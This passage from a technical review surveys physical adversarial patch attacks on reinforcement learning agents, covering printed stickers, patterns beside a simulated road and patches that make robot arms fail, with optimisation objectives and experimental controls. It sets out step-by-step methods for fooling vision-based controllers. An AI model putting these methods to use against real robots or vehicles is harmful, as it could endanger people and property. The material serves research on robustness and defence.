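| l1 | 256 × 0.5 = 128 | 128 / 28,224 = 0.0045 | 1.2 |
| l2 | √256 × 0.5 = 8 | 8 / 168 = 0.048 | 12 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 128 |

The patch's l1 norm is only four or five times that of the 0.001 perturbations in the 2017 experiments, but its l-infinity norm is about 25 times that of the largest attack in the tests of SA-DQN and RADIAL. Guarantees for small l-infinity changes therefore do not cover the patch, which leaves open whether it would defeat the hardened agents.

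A useful guarantee against patches would limit the area a patch can cover but not its colours. Raising the l-infinity limit to 0.5 would not provide one, because an attacker could then turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the picture, and no agent that relies on the picture could be guaranteed to withstand that. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) defines its attacker by area, allowing the patch any pixel values from 0 to 1 but limiting its total size.

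The figure of 0.5 is a simplification, because the size of the change can vary from frame to frame. A white patch changes a black pixel by 1 and a white pixel by 0.

### From the printed pattern to the network's input

Pan and colleagues list three obstacles for an attacker who prints a patch. The camera adds noise and shifts colours. The printer can produce only some colours, and even those differ from the colours in the file. The patch is also hard to mount at exactly the planned position and angle.

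To measure the colour error, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed 50 colours and compared them with what the camera recorded. They fitted a straight line for each of the three colour channels:

observed = k · printed + b

With invented values of 0.7 for k and 0.1 for b, black would reach the camera as 0.1 and white as 0.8, a 30% loss of contrast. An attacker can plan for such an error if it is always the same, but Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next. A DQN is somewhat easier to prepare for than a colour classifier because it receives only shades of grey, so errors in hue matter only if they change the brightness.

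Lighting affects a sticker on a screen differently from the game around it. The screen produces its own light, while paper mostly reflects the light in the room, so a white sticker may look dark when the lamps are off. Software that corrects overall brightness can't remove this difference. The agent in *Physical Atari*, for instance, subtracts the average pixel value from each observation and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels a change that brightens everything equally, but not one that affects only the patch.

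Camera noise is a smaller problem because shrinking the picture averages out much of it. If the game fills 720 by 720 camera pixels, each pixel of the 84 by 84 observation covers about 73 of them. Averaging 73 independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.012, which is small compared with a change of 0.5.

Distance and angle determine how much of a patch's pattern the camera captures. A square patch that is 16 pixels wide from one metre away is 8 pixels wide from two metres and 4 from four metres, so its area falls from 256 pixels to 16. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, it loses half its width. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports that patches are much less effective when they are smaller than 30% of the image's edge, and assumes that the attacker cannot control the camera's position. In an 84 by 84 image, 30% is 25 pixels,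 about three times the width of the example patch at two metres. The threshold may be lower for a DQN, which has to react to a ball only a pixel or two in size.

A camera pointed at a game screen can avoid some of these problems. Javed and colleagues display a square marker at each corner of the game, and their software uses the markers to straighten the picture and crop out everything else. They also fix the camera's focus and exposure. The software would straighten a sticker on the screen along with the game, which would help the attacker, but it would crop out a sticker beside the screen. A robot moving around a room doesn't have these markers to correct its view.

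Shrinking the image removes detail as well as noise. Suppose a row of the pattern alternates between black and white, with each printed square exactly as wide as one pixel of the observation. If the patch is half a pixel out of place, every pixel averages one black and one white square:

| Printed row | Values when aligned | Values when half a pixel off |
|---|---|---|
| Squares one pixel wide | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
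| Squares two pixels wide | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The fine pattern disappears, while the coarse one keeps its full contrast in half the pixels. An attacker who can't align the patch precisely therefore has to use coarse shapes, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

Once the patch is in place, it appears at the same spot in all four stacked observations. The first layer of a DQN multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A patch pixel of brightness p therefore contributes

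p · (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄),

where the four weights belong to the same position in the four observations. To detect movement, a unit needs positive weights for some observations and negative weights for others, and these largely cancel out when the pixel never changes. A still patch can hide a moving ball, but it can't easily imitate one. Someone who edits pixels can draw a fake ball in four successive positions. Even if both attackers use the same 8 by 8 region, the pixel editor can choose 256 numbers independently and the patch attacker only 64.

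Other kinds of memory can favour a pattern that stays in place. *Physical Atari* uses a moving average of the frames instead of a stack. If the newest frame makes up one eighth of the average, as the published settings suggest, a pattern shown for a single frame has an eighth of its full strength. A pattern that stays reaches 88% of full strength after 16 frames, or about half a second.

### Optimisation over random transformations

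The usual answer to these obstacles is to optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random versions of the scene. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation. Their attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and P(y | …) is the probability the classifier gives to the label y that the attacker wants. The second term keeps the change unobtrusive. In it, d measures the visible difference from the original image x, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

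A patch doesn't have to be faint, so its designer can drop the second term. With the patch formula inserted, the attacker of a DQN minimises

E[−log π(a′ | t((1 − M) · x + M · p))]

over the pattern p, where π comes from a softmax of the Q-values and a′ is the action the attacker wants. The average runs over recorded inputs x, masks M and transformations t. One round of the optimisation goes as follows:

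1. Draw some recorded inputs, patch positions and transformations at random.
2. Paste the current pattern into each input and apply the transformation.
3. Compute how each value of the pattern affects the loss, and average over all the draws.
4. Adjust the pattern slightly and move any value outside the printable range back to its limit.

Pan and colleagues minimised a sum of this kind for their robot, taking a′ to be the worst action on the unaltered image. They used random rectangles as masks so that any part of the printed pattern would work by itself, and their transformations changed the contrast, brightness and rotation.

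The two-pixel classifier g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ shows why a robust patch usually has to be more extreme. The image is (0.5, 0.5), the patch covers the first pixel, and the attacker wants g to be negative. Brighter light adds 0.15 to both pixels.

| Patch value | g in normal light | g in brighter light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 | 1.35 − 1.30 = 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40 | 1.05 − 1.30 = −0.25 |

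An attacker who considered only normal light might choose 0.30, which fails when someone switches on a lamp. The darker patch works in both cases. Athalye and colleagues observed more generally that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. If the range is too wide, no perturbation works.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" optimised its 3D-printed objects to fool a classifier under simulated changes in brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. In 100 photographs of each object, taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" 82% of the time and a baseball "espresso" 59% of the time. The attack can thus survive printing and photography even when both are modelled only roughly, but these results don't show that it would work in conditions outside the chosen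 range.

A high average success rate across viewpoints can also mean different things for different agents. A patch that works from 80% of viewpoints will probably fool a robot driving past at some point, because the robot sees it from many angles. A camera fixed in front of a screen has the same angle for the whole game, so the patch may work throughout or hardly at all.

Objects can cover a patch in a robot's surroundings, whereas a sticker on an Atari screen is always in front of the game. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, attacked robot arms in simulation with a patch lying on the table. While optimising the patch, they computed its perspective from two cameras and used the depth of the scene to leave out any part that an object covered. They also varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast at random.

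### One pattern for every frame

We derive below how much the patch attacker loses by having to keep the same pattern. The derivation does not come from a cited source.

Let S be a set of patterns for a given region, and let the victim's weights stay fixed. A per-frame attacker follows a rule σ, which picks a pattern from S at every decision and may use everything that has happened so far. Let J(σ) be the victim's expected return under that rule. A fixed attacker picks one pattern p from S before the game and always shows it. Since "always show p" is itself a rule that the per-frame attacker could follow,

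lowest J(σ) over all rules ≤ lowest J(always p) over all p in S.

An attacker limited to one fixed pattern can therefore do no more harm than the best attacker who can choose a different pattern from the same set for each frame. The two may do equal harm if one pattern is best in every frame. If one pattern fools the agent only when the ball is high and another only when it is low, the per-frame attacker can switch between them and do more harm.

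This limit also applies to an attacker who sees the start of an episode and then commits to a pattern. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) studies such an attacker, who computes a patch from the first K frames and applies it unchanged to all later ones. Unlike a pattern made for every episode, this patch can suit the particular scene, but the attacker still can't adjust it to what happens afterwards.

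The inequality compares the best possible attackers. Real per-frame attackers use rules of thumb, so an experiment can show that a fixed pattern does more harm than a per-frame attack without contradicting the inequality. The inequality also extends to physical patches, provided that S includes every form the pattern might take in the camera image. If an agent could withstand every per-frame attack within such a set, a printed patch in the same region could not harm it more than those attacks do.

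This does not hold when the two attackers choose from different sets of changes. Suppose a game ends after one decision. The agent sees one observation of 7,056 mid-grey pixels and compares two actions using a weighted sum of the pixels, with each weight equal to 1, −1 or 0. One attacker may add a haze that changes each pixel by up to 0.01. The other may choose any pattern for one 8 by 8 patch, which changes each covered pixel by up to 0.5.

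| Pixels with a weight of 1 or −1 | Lead of the preferred action | Largest shift by the haze | Largest shift by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,056 | 50 | 70.6 | 32 |
| Only the 64 under the patch | 20 | 0.64 | 32 |

The haze changes only the first agent's action, and the patch changes only the second's, so neither attacker is stronger against every agent. An agent's score under faint perturbations therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage a patch might do, and measuring that damage requires tests with patches.

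### Hiding the ball or misleading the network

A patch can do harm just by hiding part of the game. The ball in Pong is small enough in the observation for an 8 by 8 patch to cover it completely. If the ball moves two pixels per decision, it can stay behind the patch for four decisions, and by the fourth it is missing from every frame in the stack. A person with the same view would also lose track of the ball, so this kind of damage reveals little about the network, even though the player still loses the point.

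To separate deception from occlusion, experimenters need to compare the optimised patch with controls:

- A blank patch of the same size in the same place hides the same part of the scene. Whatever damage it does comes mainly from hiding things.
- A random patch hides just as much and also adds an unfamiliar texture. If it does as much damage as the optimised patch, the optimisation has achieved nothing.
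- The same patch elsewhere keeps the pattern but hides something else. If it still works there, hiding a particular object can't be the explanation.

Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a real toaster as another control, to check whether their patch worked better than an ordinary picture of the object they wanted the classifier to report. For Pong, the equivalent would be a patch with a plain white ball on it.

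Liu and colleagues included two of these controls in their robot simulations. They optimised the patch using a control model called FastWAM and then also tried it on another, LaWAM. The table gives the share of tasks that the robot completed, with 400 runs for each figure:

| | FastWAM | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95.50% | 99.00% |
| Random patch beneath the object | 62.25% | 92.25% |
| Optimised patch elsewhere on the table | 73.25% to 85.75% | 81.25% to 91.00% |
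| Optimised patch beneath the object | 32.50% | 36.75% |

For FastWAM, the random patch alone caused more than half of the total drop. Without that control, a reader would have attributed this damage to the optimisation. For LaWAM, the random patch caused only about a ninth of the drop. The object stood on top of the patch, so the patch didn't hide it, and the random pattern probably did damage by making the background unfamiliar. A blank patch therefore can't replace a random one as a control.

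Subtracting the blank patch's failures from the optimised patch's, to correct for hiding, can underestimate how often the optimised patch deceives the model. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which tests models that locate people in images, counts only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. Suppose the grey patch causes failures in 40 of 100 images and the optimised patch causes failures in the same 40 and another 30. The raw success rate is 70%, and subtraction gives 30%. Counting only the 60 images in which the grey patch caused no failure gives 30 out of 60, or 50%.

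This method is harder to apply to a game, because once one action differs, the frames that follow differ too. An experimenter could record a normal game, paste both patches into the recorded inputs and count the decisions in which only the optimised patch changes the action. The experimenter would still need to run full games with each patch to find out whether those changes lower the score.

### A sticker on the lens and an opponent on the floor

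The sticker that Li and colleagues put on a camera lens has features of both attackers. It is a printed object, but it affects every picture the camera takes and moves with the camera. Because the lens can't focus on something so close, small opaque dots on the sticker become blurry, translucent spots in the picture. For a dot of colour γ, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ,

where α is largest at the centre of the dot and fades towards zero with distance. This is the patch formula with a soft-edged mask. At the centre of a dot with α = 0.3, 70% of the original brightness remains. The pixel can still change by up to 0.3, far more than the guarantees for hardened agents allow.

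Li and colleagues photographed the same scenes with and without a printed dot to find out which spots a sticker could produce. The attacker could then choose the positions of up to ten dots and pick each colour from a list of ten. On real video, the stickers made a classifier give the chosen wrong label about half the time, in one example labelling a keyboard as a computer mouse. Viewing angle and distance don't affect where the spots appear, because the sticker is fixed to the lens. But the attacker needs physical access to the camera, and the blur rules out fine patterns like those of UAP-O.

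An attacker can also produce a misleading view without adding any pattern. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls the victim's opponent in games between simulated robots. In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker's blocker never stood up and won 86% of the time by lying on the floor in contorted positions. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim and could see the victim's actions but not its weights.

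Gleave and colleagues also checked that the opponent won by influencing what the victim observed. They replaced the victim's information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This masked victim did worse against the normal opponent, losing 78% of its games, but won 99% against the one on the floor. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the unmasked victim, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat it. These tests serve the same purpose as the controls for a patch.

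The victims observed joint positions rather than images, so the result does not directly apply to a DQN. Unlike a patch, the opponent can react at every step, as a per-frame attacker can, but only with moves that the game allows. It also changes the game itself, whereas a sticker on a screen leaves the ball and the paddles where they are. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) similarly distinguishes controlling another agent from placing physical objects in the victim's surroundings.

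## Experiments with patches in game frames, on a robot and beside a road

The patch attacks on Atari agents used software to insert the pattern into the image. The tests with printed patterns used robots performing tasks other than playing Atari. Researchers have also placed patterns in simulated scenes, where the agent sees them from changing positions but no printer or camera is used.

### A patch in the frames of a game

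In the master's thesis *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023), Tong attacked DQNs in Atari games and PPO agents in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The attack first chooses a position for the patch and then trains a pattern for that position.

Choosing the position first saves computation. An 8 by 8 patch fits into an 84 by 84 observation in 77 × 77 = 5,929 positions, and training a pattern for each would take almost 6,000 times as long as training one. But this method may miss the best position, because the most promising position before training is not necessarily the one where a trained pattern does the most harm.

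Tong compared the patches with FGSM and PGD under the same limit on the total perturbation, and the results were comparable. What this says about patches depends on how one measures the total. Suppose FGSM may change each of the 7,056 pixels in an observation by 0.01. An 8 by 8 patch with the same total could then do the following:

| Norm | Total for FGSM | What the patch may do |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 70.6 | Turn all 64 pixels from black to white |
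| l2 | 0.84 | Change each pixel by 0.105, or 27 grey levels |
| l-infinity | 0.01 | Change each pixel by 2.5 grey levels |

Under the l1 norm, the patch can use every shade from black to white, as a sticker would, while under the l2 norm it is a faint square. Someone who prints a patch has no reason to make it faint. A good result under the l1 norm would fit the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which concentrated changes did more damage than faint changes spread across the frame at matched budgets. Such a result would be more surprising if the patch stayed the same throughout the game, since FGSM and PGD normally compute a new perturbation for each frame.

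Tong also tested whether the patches transfer, though the thesis's abstract gives no result for this.

### Reconstructing what the patch covers

As a defence, Tong designed the Context Re-Constructor, which reconstructs the agent's input when a patch has corrupted it. The reconstruction reveals where the patch is. Tong then applied either a mask defence or a recover defence. Judging by their names, the first blanks out the patched region and the second fills it with the reconstructed picture.

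This method locates a patch most easily when the patch differs strongly from what should be there. If a pixel arrives as 1.0 and its reconstructed value is 0.2, the difference of 0.8 is easy to detect. A perturbation that changes each pixel by 0.01 would probably be lost among the ordinary reconstruction errors, so the method should suit patches better than faint perturbations. An attacker who knows about the method could try a patch that looks like part of the game, such as a second ball in Pong.

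Neither remedy can recover information that the patch hides. Masking turns an optimised patch into a blank one, which removes the misleading pattern but still covers the ball. Filling in the region should work well for a background that never changes, as in Pong, but to draw the ball in the right place, the program would have to work out its path from earlier frames that show it. Even a defence that finds the patch every time may therefore leave about as much damage as a blank sticker would cause.

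### Which patch came first

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published a test of a printed patch on a robot controlled by a DQN. They believed they were the first to attack a physical robot of this kind. Tong therefore made too broad a claim in a May 2023 thesis by writing that nobody had yet tried adversarial patches on deep reinforcement learning.

Pan and colleagues wrote an early version of their paper in 2019 that covers only simulated agents. They had added the robot by the time they prepared the preprint for the AAMAS conference of May 2022.

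Attacks that place patterns in simulated scenes also predate the thesis. In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues placed a pattern beside a simulated road. They also cite two driving studies from 2020, one in which Kong and colleagues put misleading pictures on advertising boards and one in which Yang and colleagues painted patterns on the road. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who chaired Tong's thesis committee, co-wrote the road-painting study. Tong may therefore have meant only patches that software pastes into an agent's images, and that narrower claim may be right for Atari and Procgen.

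### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

Pan and colleagues used an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera, in a closed playground. At each step, its DQN chose whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for a collision. A run ended when the robot hit the wall or after 200 steps, so the highest possible return was 600.

They computed one pattern with the network's weights and another from queries with adaptive sampling. Both patterns were meant to make the robot take the action that its network rated lowest on the original camera image. They printed the altered image, cut out a random piece and mounted it in the robot's view. A patch designed for one shape and one place might have done better than a random piece.

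They tried five mounting positions and put the robot at 50 viewing angles, from −60 to 60 degrees. The table gives the success rate over all angles:

| Position of the patch | Weights known | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |

The patch's position affected the success rate more than access to the weights did. Moving the patch from the front to the left lowered the rate by 21 or 22 percentage points, while relying on queries instead of the weights lowered it by 4 to 10. The positions ranked in the same order for both methods. An attacker who can query a copy of the robot's network therefore seems to lose little by not knowing the weights, provided the patch is in the right place.

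The number of trials behind these rates is unclear. With one trial at each of the 50 angles, every rate would be a multiple of 2%, which 55% and 33% are not. With 100 trials per position, a rate could easily be off by five percentage points by chance, so the difference between 55% and 50% may not be real. However, the patch computed with the weights did better in all five positions.

Each success rate combines all 50 angles, so a rate of 50% could mean that the patch works head-on and fails from the side, or that it works half the time from every angle.

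A success also appears to mean that the robot chose the target action once, from one spot. The harm depends on the situation, since a needless turn on open ground forfeits 3 points, while driving into the wall brings a 10-point penalty and ends the run. A robot farther from the wall might also have to make several wrong decisions in a row before it hits anything. Such success rates are good evidence that a printed pattern can change a robot's next move, but it is hard to infer from them how badly the robot would drive over a whole run.

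The paper's main text describes no test with a blank or random patch. The robot would not have taken the target action on the original image, so the patch had some effect. But the pattern may have misled the network, or the patch may simply have hidden part of the view. The high success rate in front fits both explanations, because a patch there is also likely to hide the most important part of the view. Repeating the 50 views with a plain sheet of paper would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

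### A pattern beside the road

Pan and colleagues tried to cause one wrong action, while Buddareddygari and colleagues tried to lead a car to a chosen place. Lin and colleagues had done something similar in Atari games with the enchanting attack, but they computed a new perturbation at every step. The attacker beside the road has to steer the car throughout with a single pattern.

The victim agent drove in CarRacing, a simulator that shows a race track from above. It received the last four grey images and controlled the steering, acceleration and braking. It had learned with an actor-critic algorithm related to A3C, so it was not a DQN. The pattern was a 25 by 30 pixel rectangle on the ground next to the track. That is about 8% of the simulator's standard 96 by 96 picture, nine times the share that an 8 by 8 patch covers in an Atari observation.

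The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

Σ ‖oₜ − o_target‖²,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to T, oₜ is the view at step t without the pattern, and o_target is a picture of the car where the attacker wants it to be. The time window T was 25 steps. Since every step counts, the attacker does better if the car arrives early and stays there.

To improve the pattern, the attacker has to know how each pixel in it affects where the car goes. The simulator produces the next picture but no gradient, so Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a dynamics model, a pair of networks that imitates the simulator. One network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers. The other has a memory and predicts the next compressed picture from the current one and the car's action. They collected the training data by letting the victim drive with random noise added to its actions, so that the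 data also covered what happens when a car leaves the road.

The attacker also needs the victim's weights and the rules by which the car's position, speed and steering angle change. Each round of the optimisation goes as follows:

1. Restart the simulator with the same track and the same starting point.
2. Calculate from the car's position where the pattern appears in the view, and draw it there at the correct angle.
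3. Let the victim choose an action from the altered view.
4. Predict the next view with the dynamics model and add its distance from the target picture to the loss.
5. Carry out the action in the simulator, and repeat from step 2 until the time window ends.
6. Adjust the pattern to reduce the total loss.

They ran 1,000 such rounds for each pattern. Because every round began on the same track, a finished pattern had to work on only one stretch of road. UAP-O lowered the return in new episodes, which is a much harder task.

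The pattern has one advantage over a sticker on a game screen because it moves through the car's view as the car drives. It appears in a slightly different place in each of the victim's four stacked images, so a network that detects movement can respond to it even though the pattern itself never changes.

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, and compared each optimised pattern with ten random ones. The change in actions is the mean squared difference from what the victim does without any pattern:

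| Road | Change in actions, random pattern | Change in actions, optimised pattern | Change in reward, random pattern | Change in reward, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.70% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.26% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.72% | −32.15% |

On the straight road and the left turn, random patterns changed the actions half as much as the optimised ones but did not reduce the reward. The optimised patterns must therefore have done more than show the agent something unfamiliar. On the right turn, the random patterns reduced the reward a third as much as the optimised ones and changed the actions about three quarters as much, so the optimisation contributed less.

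The attack brought the car to the target location in all three cases, but how the car stood there did not quite match the target picture. On the straight road, for instance, the picture showed the car completely off the road on the right, but the attacked car ended up only partly off it.

Another test on the straight road varied ε, which was 0.9 in the main experiment. In the paper's formulas, the pattern replaces the ground under it, so ε limits the pattern's brightness rather than its difference from the ground. At ε = 0.1, the pattern is an almost black rectangle. It changed the actions by 0.064, exactly as much as the random patterns did, so this setting works as an unplanned control. The change rose to 0.069 at ε = 0.3, 0.107 at 0.5 and 0.126 at 0.9. The attack evidently needs strong contrast, which paint or a printed board could provide.

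To test how precisely an attacker has to place the pattern, they moved it to other positions beside the straight road without retraining it. It worked as well or better closer to the track, and less well when it was so far away that part of it was out of view. It was probably more tolerant of shifts than the single-position patches of Karmon and colleagues because the car's movement had taken it through many positions in view during the optimisation.

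The pattern also has to stay in view. The car ended up further from the target picture with a time window of 30 steps than with one of 25, because it passed the pattern before the longer window ended.

The experiment took place in a simulator, and the attacker knew the agent's weights. Because the view is from above, the pattern also changes little in size, unlike a billboard that a driver approaches. The experiment shows that a single unchanging pattern can steer an agent over a short distance, but it doesn't test whether the pattern would still work when printed and seen through a camera in changing light.

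### Printed patches and robot arms

Researchers have since tried printed patches on vision-language-action models, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues attacked two such models, OpenVLA and Hume. Their attacker computes the patch from the first K images of a run and then leaves it in place.

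The attacker needs information from inside the model, including its attention, the numbers that set how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image. The attack places the patch on the region of 42 by 42 pixels with the highest total attention in the last of the K images. It then looks for a pattern that minimises

−Σ d² − 12 · Σ cos φ.

Here d is how far the patch moves the centre of the model's attention for an object named in the instruction, such as a bowl. The attacker tries 100 random directions and keeps the one that would add the most curvature to the arm's path, and φ is the angle between that direction and the arm's next movement. Minimising the expression shifts the attention as far as possible and pushes the arm into a sharp turn.

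They tested OpenVLA on four sets of simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each set. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot failed:

| Images the attacker saw | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

A run in the Long set can last 520 steps, so 30 images are only 6% of it. A pattern based on that short stretch still worked on the rest of the run. Three earlier patch attacks did worse with the same 30 images. The best of them made the robot fail in 57% to 64% of runs, depending on the set. But those attacks were designed for an attacker who sees the whole run, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would work in that case. All these failure rates include any runs that the robot would have failed without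 a patch.

Both terms in the objective raised the failure rate. With 30 images, the rate averaged 81% over the four sets. It fell to 64% without the attention term and to 67% without the term for the arm's path.

Simple image processing hardly helped the robot. JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. The patch probably relies on coarse shapes, which would also help it stay effective when seen through a camera.

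This scenario would be hard to carry out with a printed patch, because computing the pattern took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the attacker would then have to print and mount it while the robot was still working. A more realistic attacker would record the start of one run and use the patch in later runs of the same task. That attacker would also have time to record a whole run, so the limit to the first K images would matter less.

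Wang and colleagues did test a printed patch on a real arm that OpenVLA controlled. The patch measured 18 by 18 centimetres and stood on a rigid support, roughly facing the overhead camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it:

| Task | No patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger to another bowl | 58% | 8% |

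These success rates cover whole tasks, so they are better evidence of practical harm than the single decisions in the Vector robot test. But Wang and colleagues describe no blank or random patch in this test either, so some of the failures may have occurred simply because a large, unfamiliar object was in the robot's view.

The simulations by Liu and colleagues did include a random patch, which made the FastWAM model lose about a third of its successes. As a rough estimate, the same proportional loss would have lowered the real arm's success rates to about 47% and 38%, still far above 12% and 8%. The printed pattern therefore probably caused much of the drop, although a different robot and model could react quite differently to a random patch.

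Liu and colleagues also tested whether one patch could work on new tasks and an unknown network at the same time, which had been doubtful for fixed perturbations in Atari games. They optimised the patch on one model and one set of tasks, then tried it on another model, Cosmos Policy, with tasks not used in the optimisation. Cosmos Policy completed every task without a patch, 7% or 8% with the two versions of their patch, and 21% under the strongest competing attack. The patch transferred much better than the attack Hussenot and colleagues tried in their preliminary test in Air Raid. However, Liu and colleagues ran their test in simulation, and the robot models they used may have more in common than two separately trained DQNs.

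### An Atari game in front of a camera

A limited search found no published test of a physical patch on an agent that plays Atari games. *Physical Atari*, by Javed and colleagues, describes a platform that would make such a test possible. The whole system, with its camera, 5-inch game screen and joystick robot, costs less than 1,000 dollars to build.

It is also reliable enough for the many repetitions needed to compare patches. Agents learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo on it in runs of about five and a half hours. These experiments took nearly 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

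The game picture on a 5-inch screen is at most about 6 centimetres high, so a patch that covers 8 of 84 pixels in each direction could be a sticker less than 6 millimetres wide. It would cover about 12 by 12 pixels in the 128 by 128 images that this agent receives.

The sticker would have to stay clear of the square markers at the corners of the screen, because covering one might disable the agent without deceiving it. Two more markers at the side of the screen convey the agent's reward. One shows the reward's value, and the other changes whenever a new reward arrives. If an attacker stuck a printed copy of the marker for −1 over the value marker, an agent that was still learning might count every point it won as a loss. An experiment on altered observations would have to rule this out, because it would be an attack on the reward.

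The agent differs from a standard DQN in ways that could affect the result. Its input is in colour, so errors in a printer's colours matter more. It also receives a summary of its recent actions, which a sticker cannot change. Its network has the kind of layers that, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, helped an A3C agent withstand faint perturbations, but those layers may well not protect against a full-contrast sticker.

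An experimenter could instead put a standard DQN on the platform. Javed and colleagues suggest testing how well agents that have trained for a long time in simulation play through the camera. The experimenter would first have to check that the DQN still plays well without a sticker, because if the change from emulator to camera alone ruined its play, a patch could not make it much worse.

Even small differences in equipment can affect how well an agent plays. Javed and colleagues trained agents for six hours on one robot, then tested them on that robot and on another of the same design. The agents did worse on the other robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a small margin. A test of patches should therefore use one robot throughout and alternate between games with and without the sticker. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused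 by a slightly worn joystick or a bumped camera could be mistaken for a successful attack.

When Javed and colleagues let the agents keep learning on the other robot, the agents played Pong and Kangaroo better. An agent could probably adapt to a sticker in the same way, since the sticker looks the same in every game. To measure how much a patch harms a trained agent, the experimenter would have to switch off learning before putting the patch on the screen.
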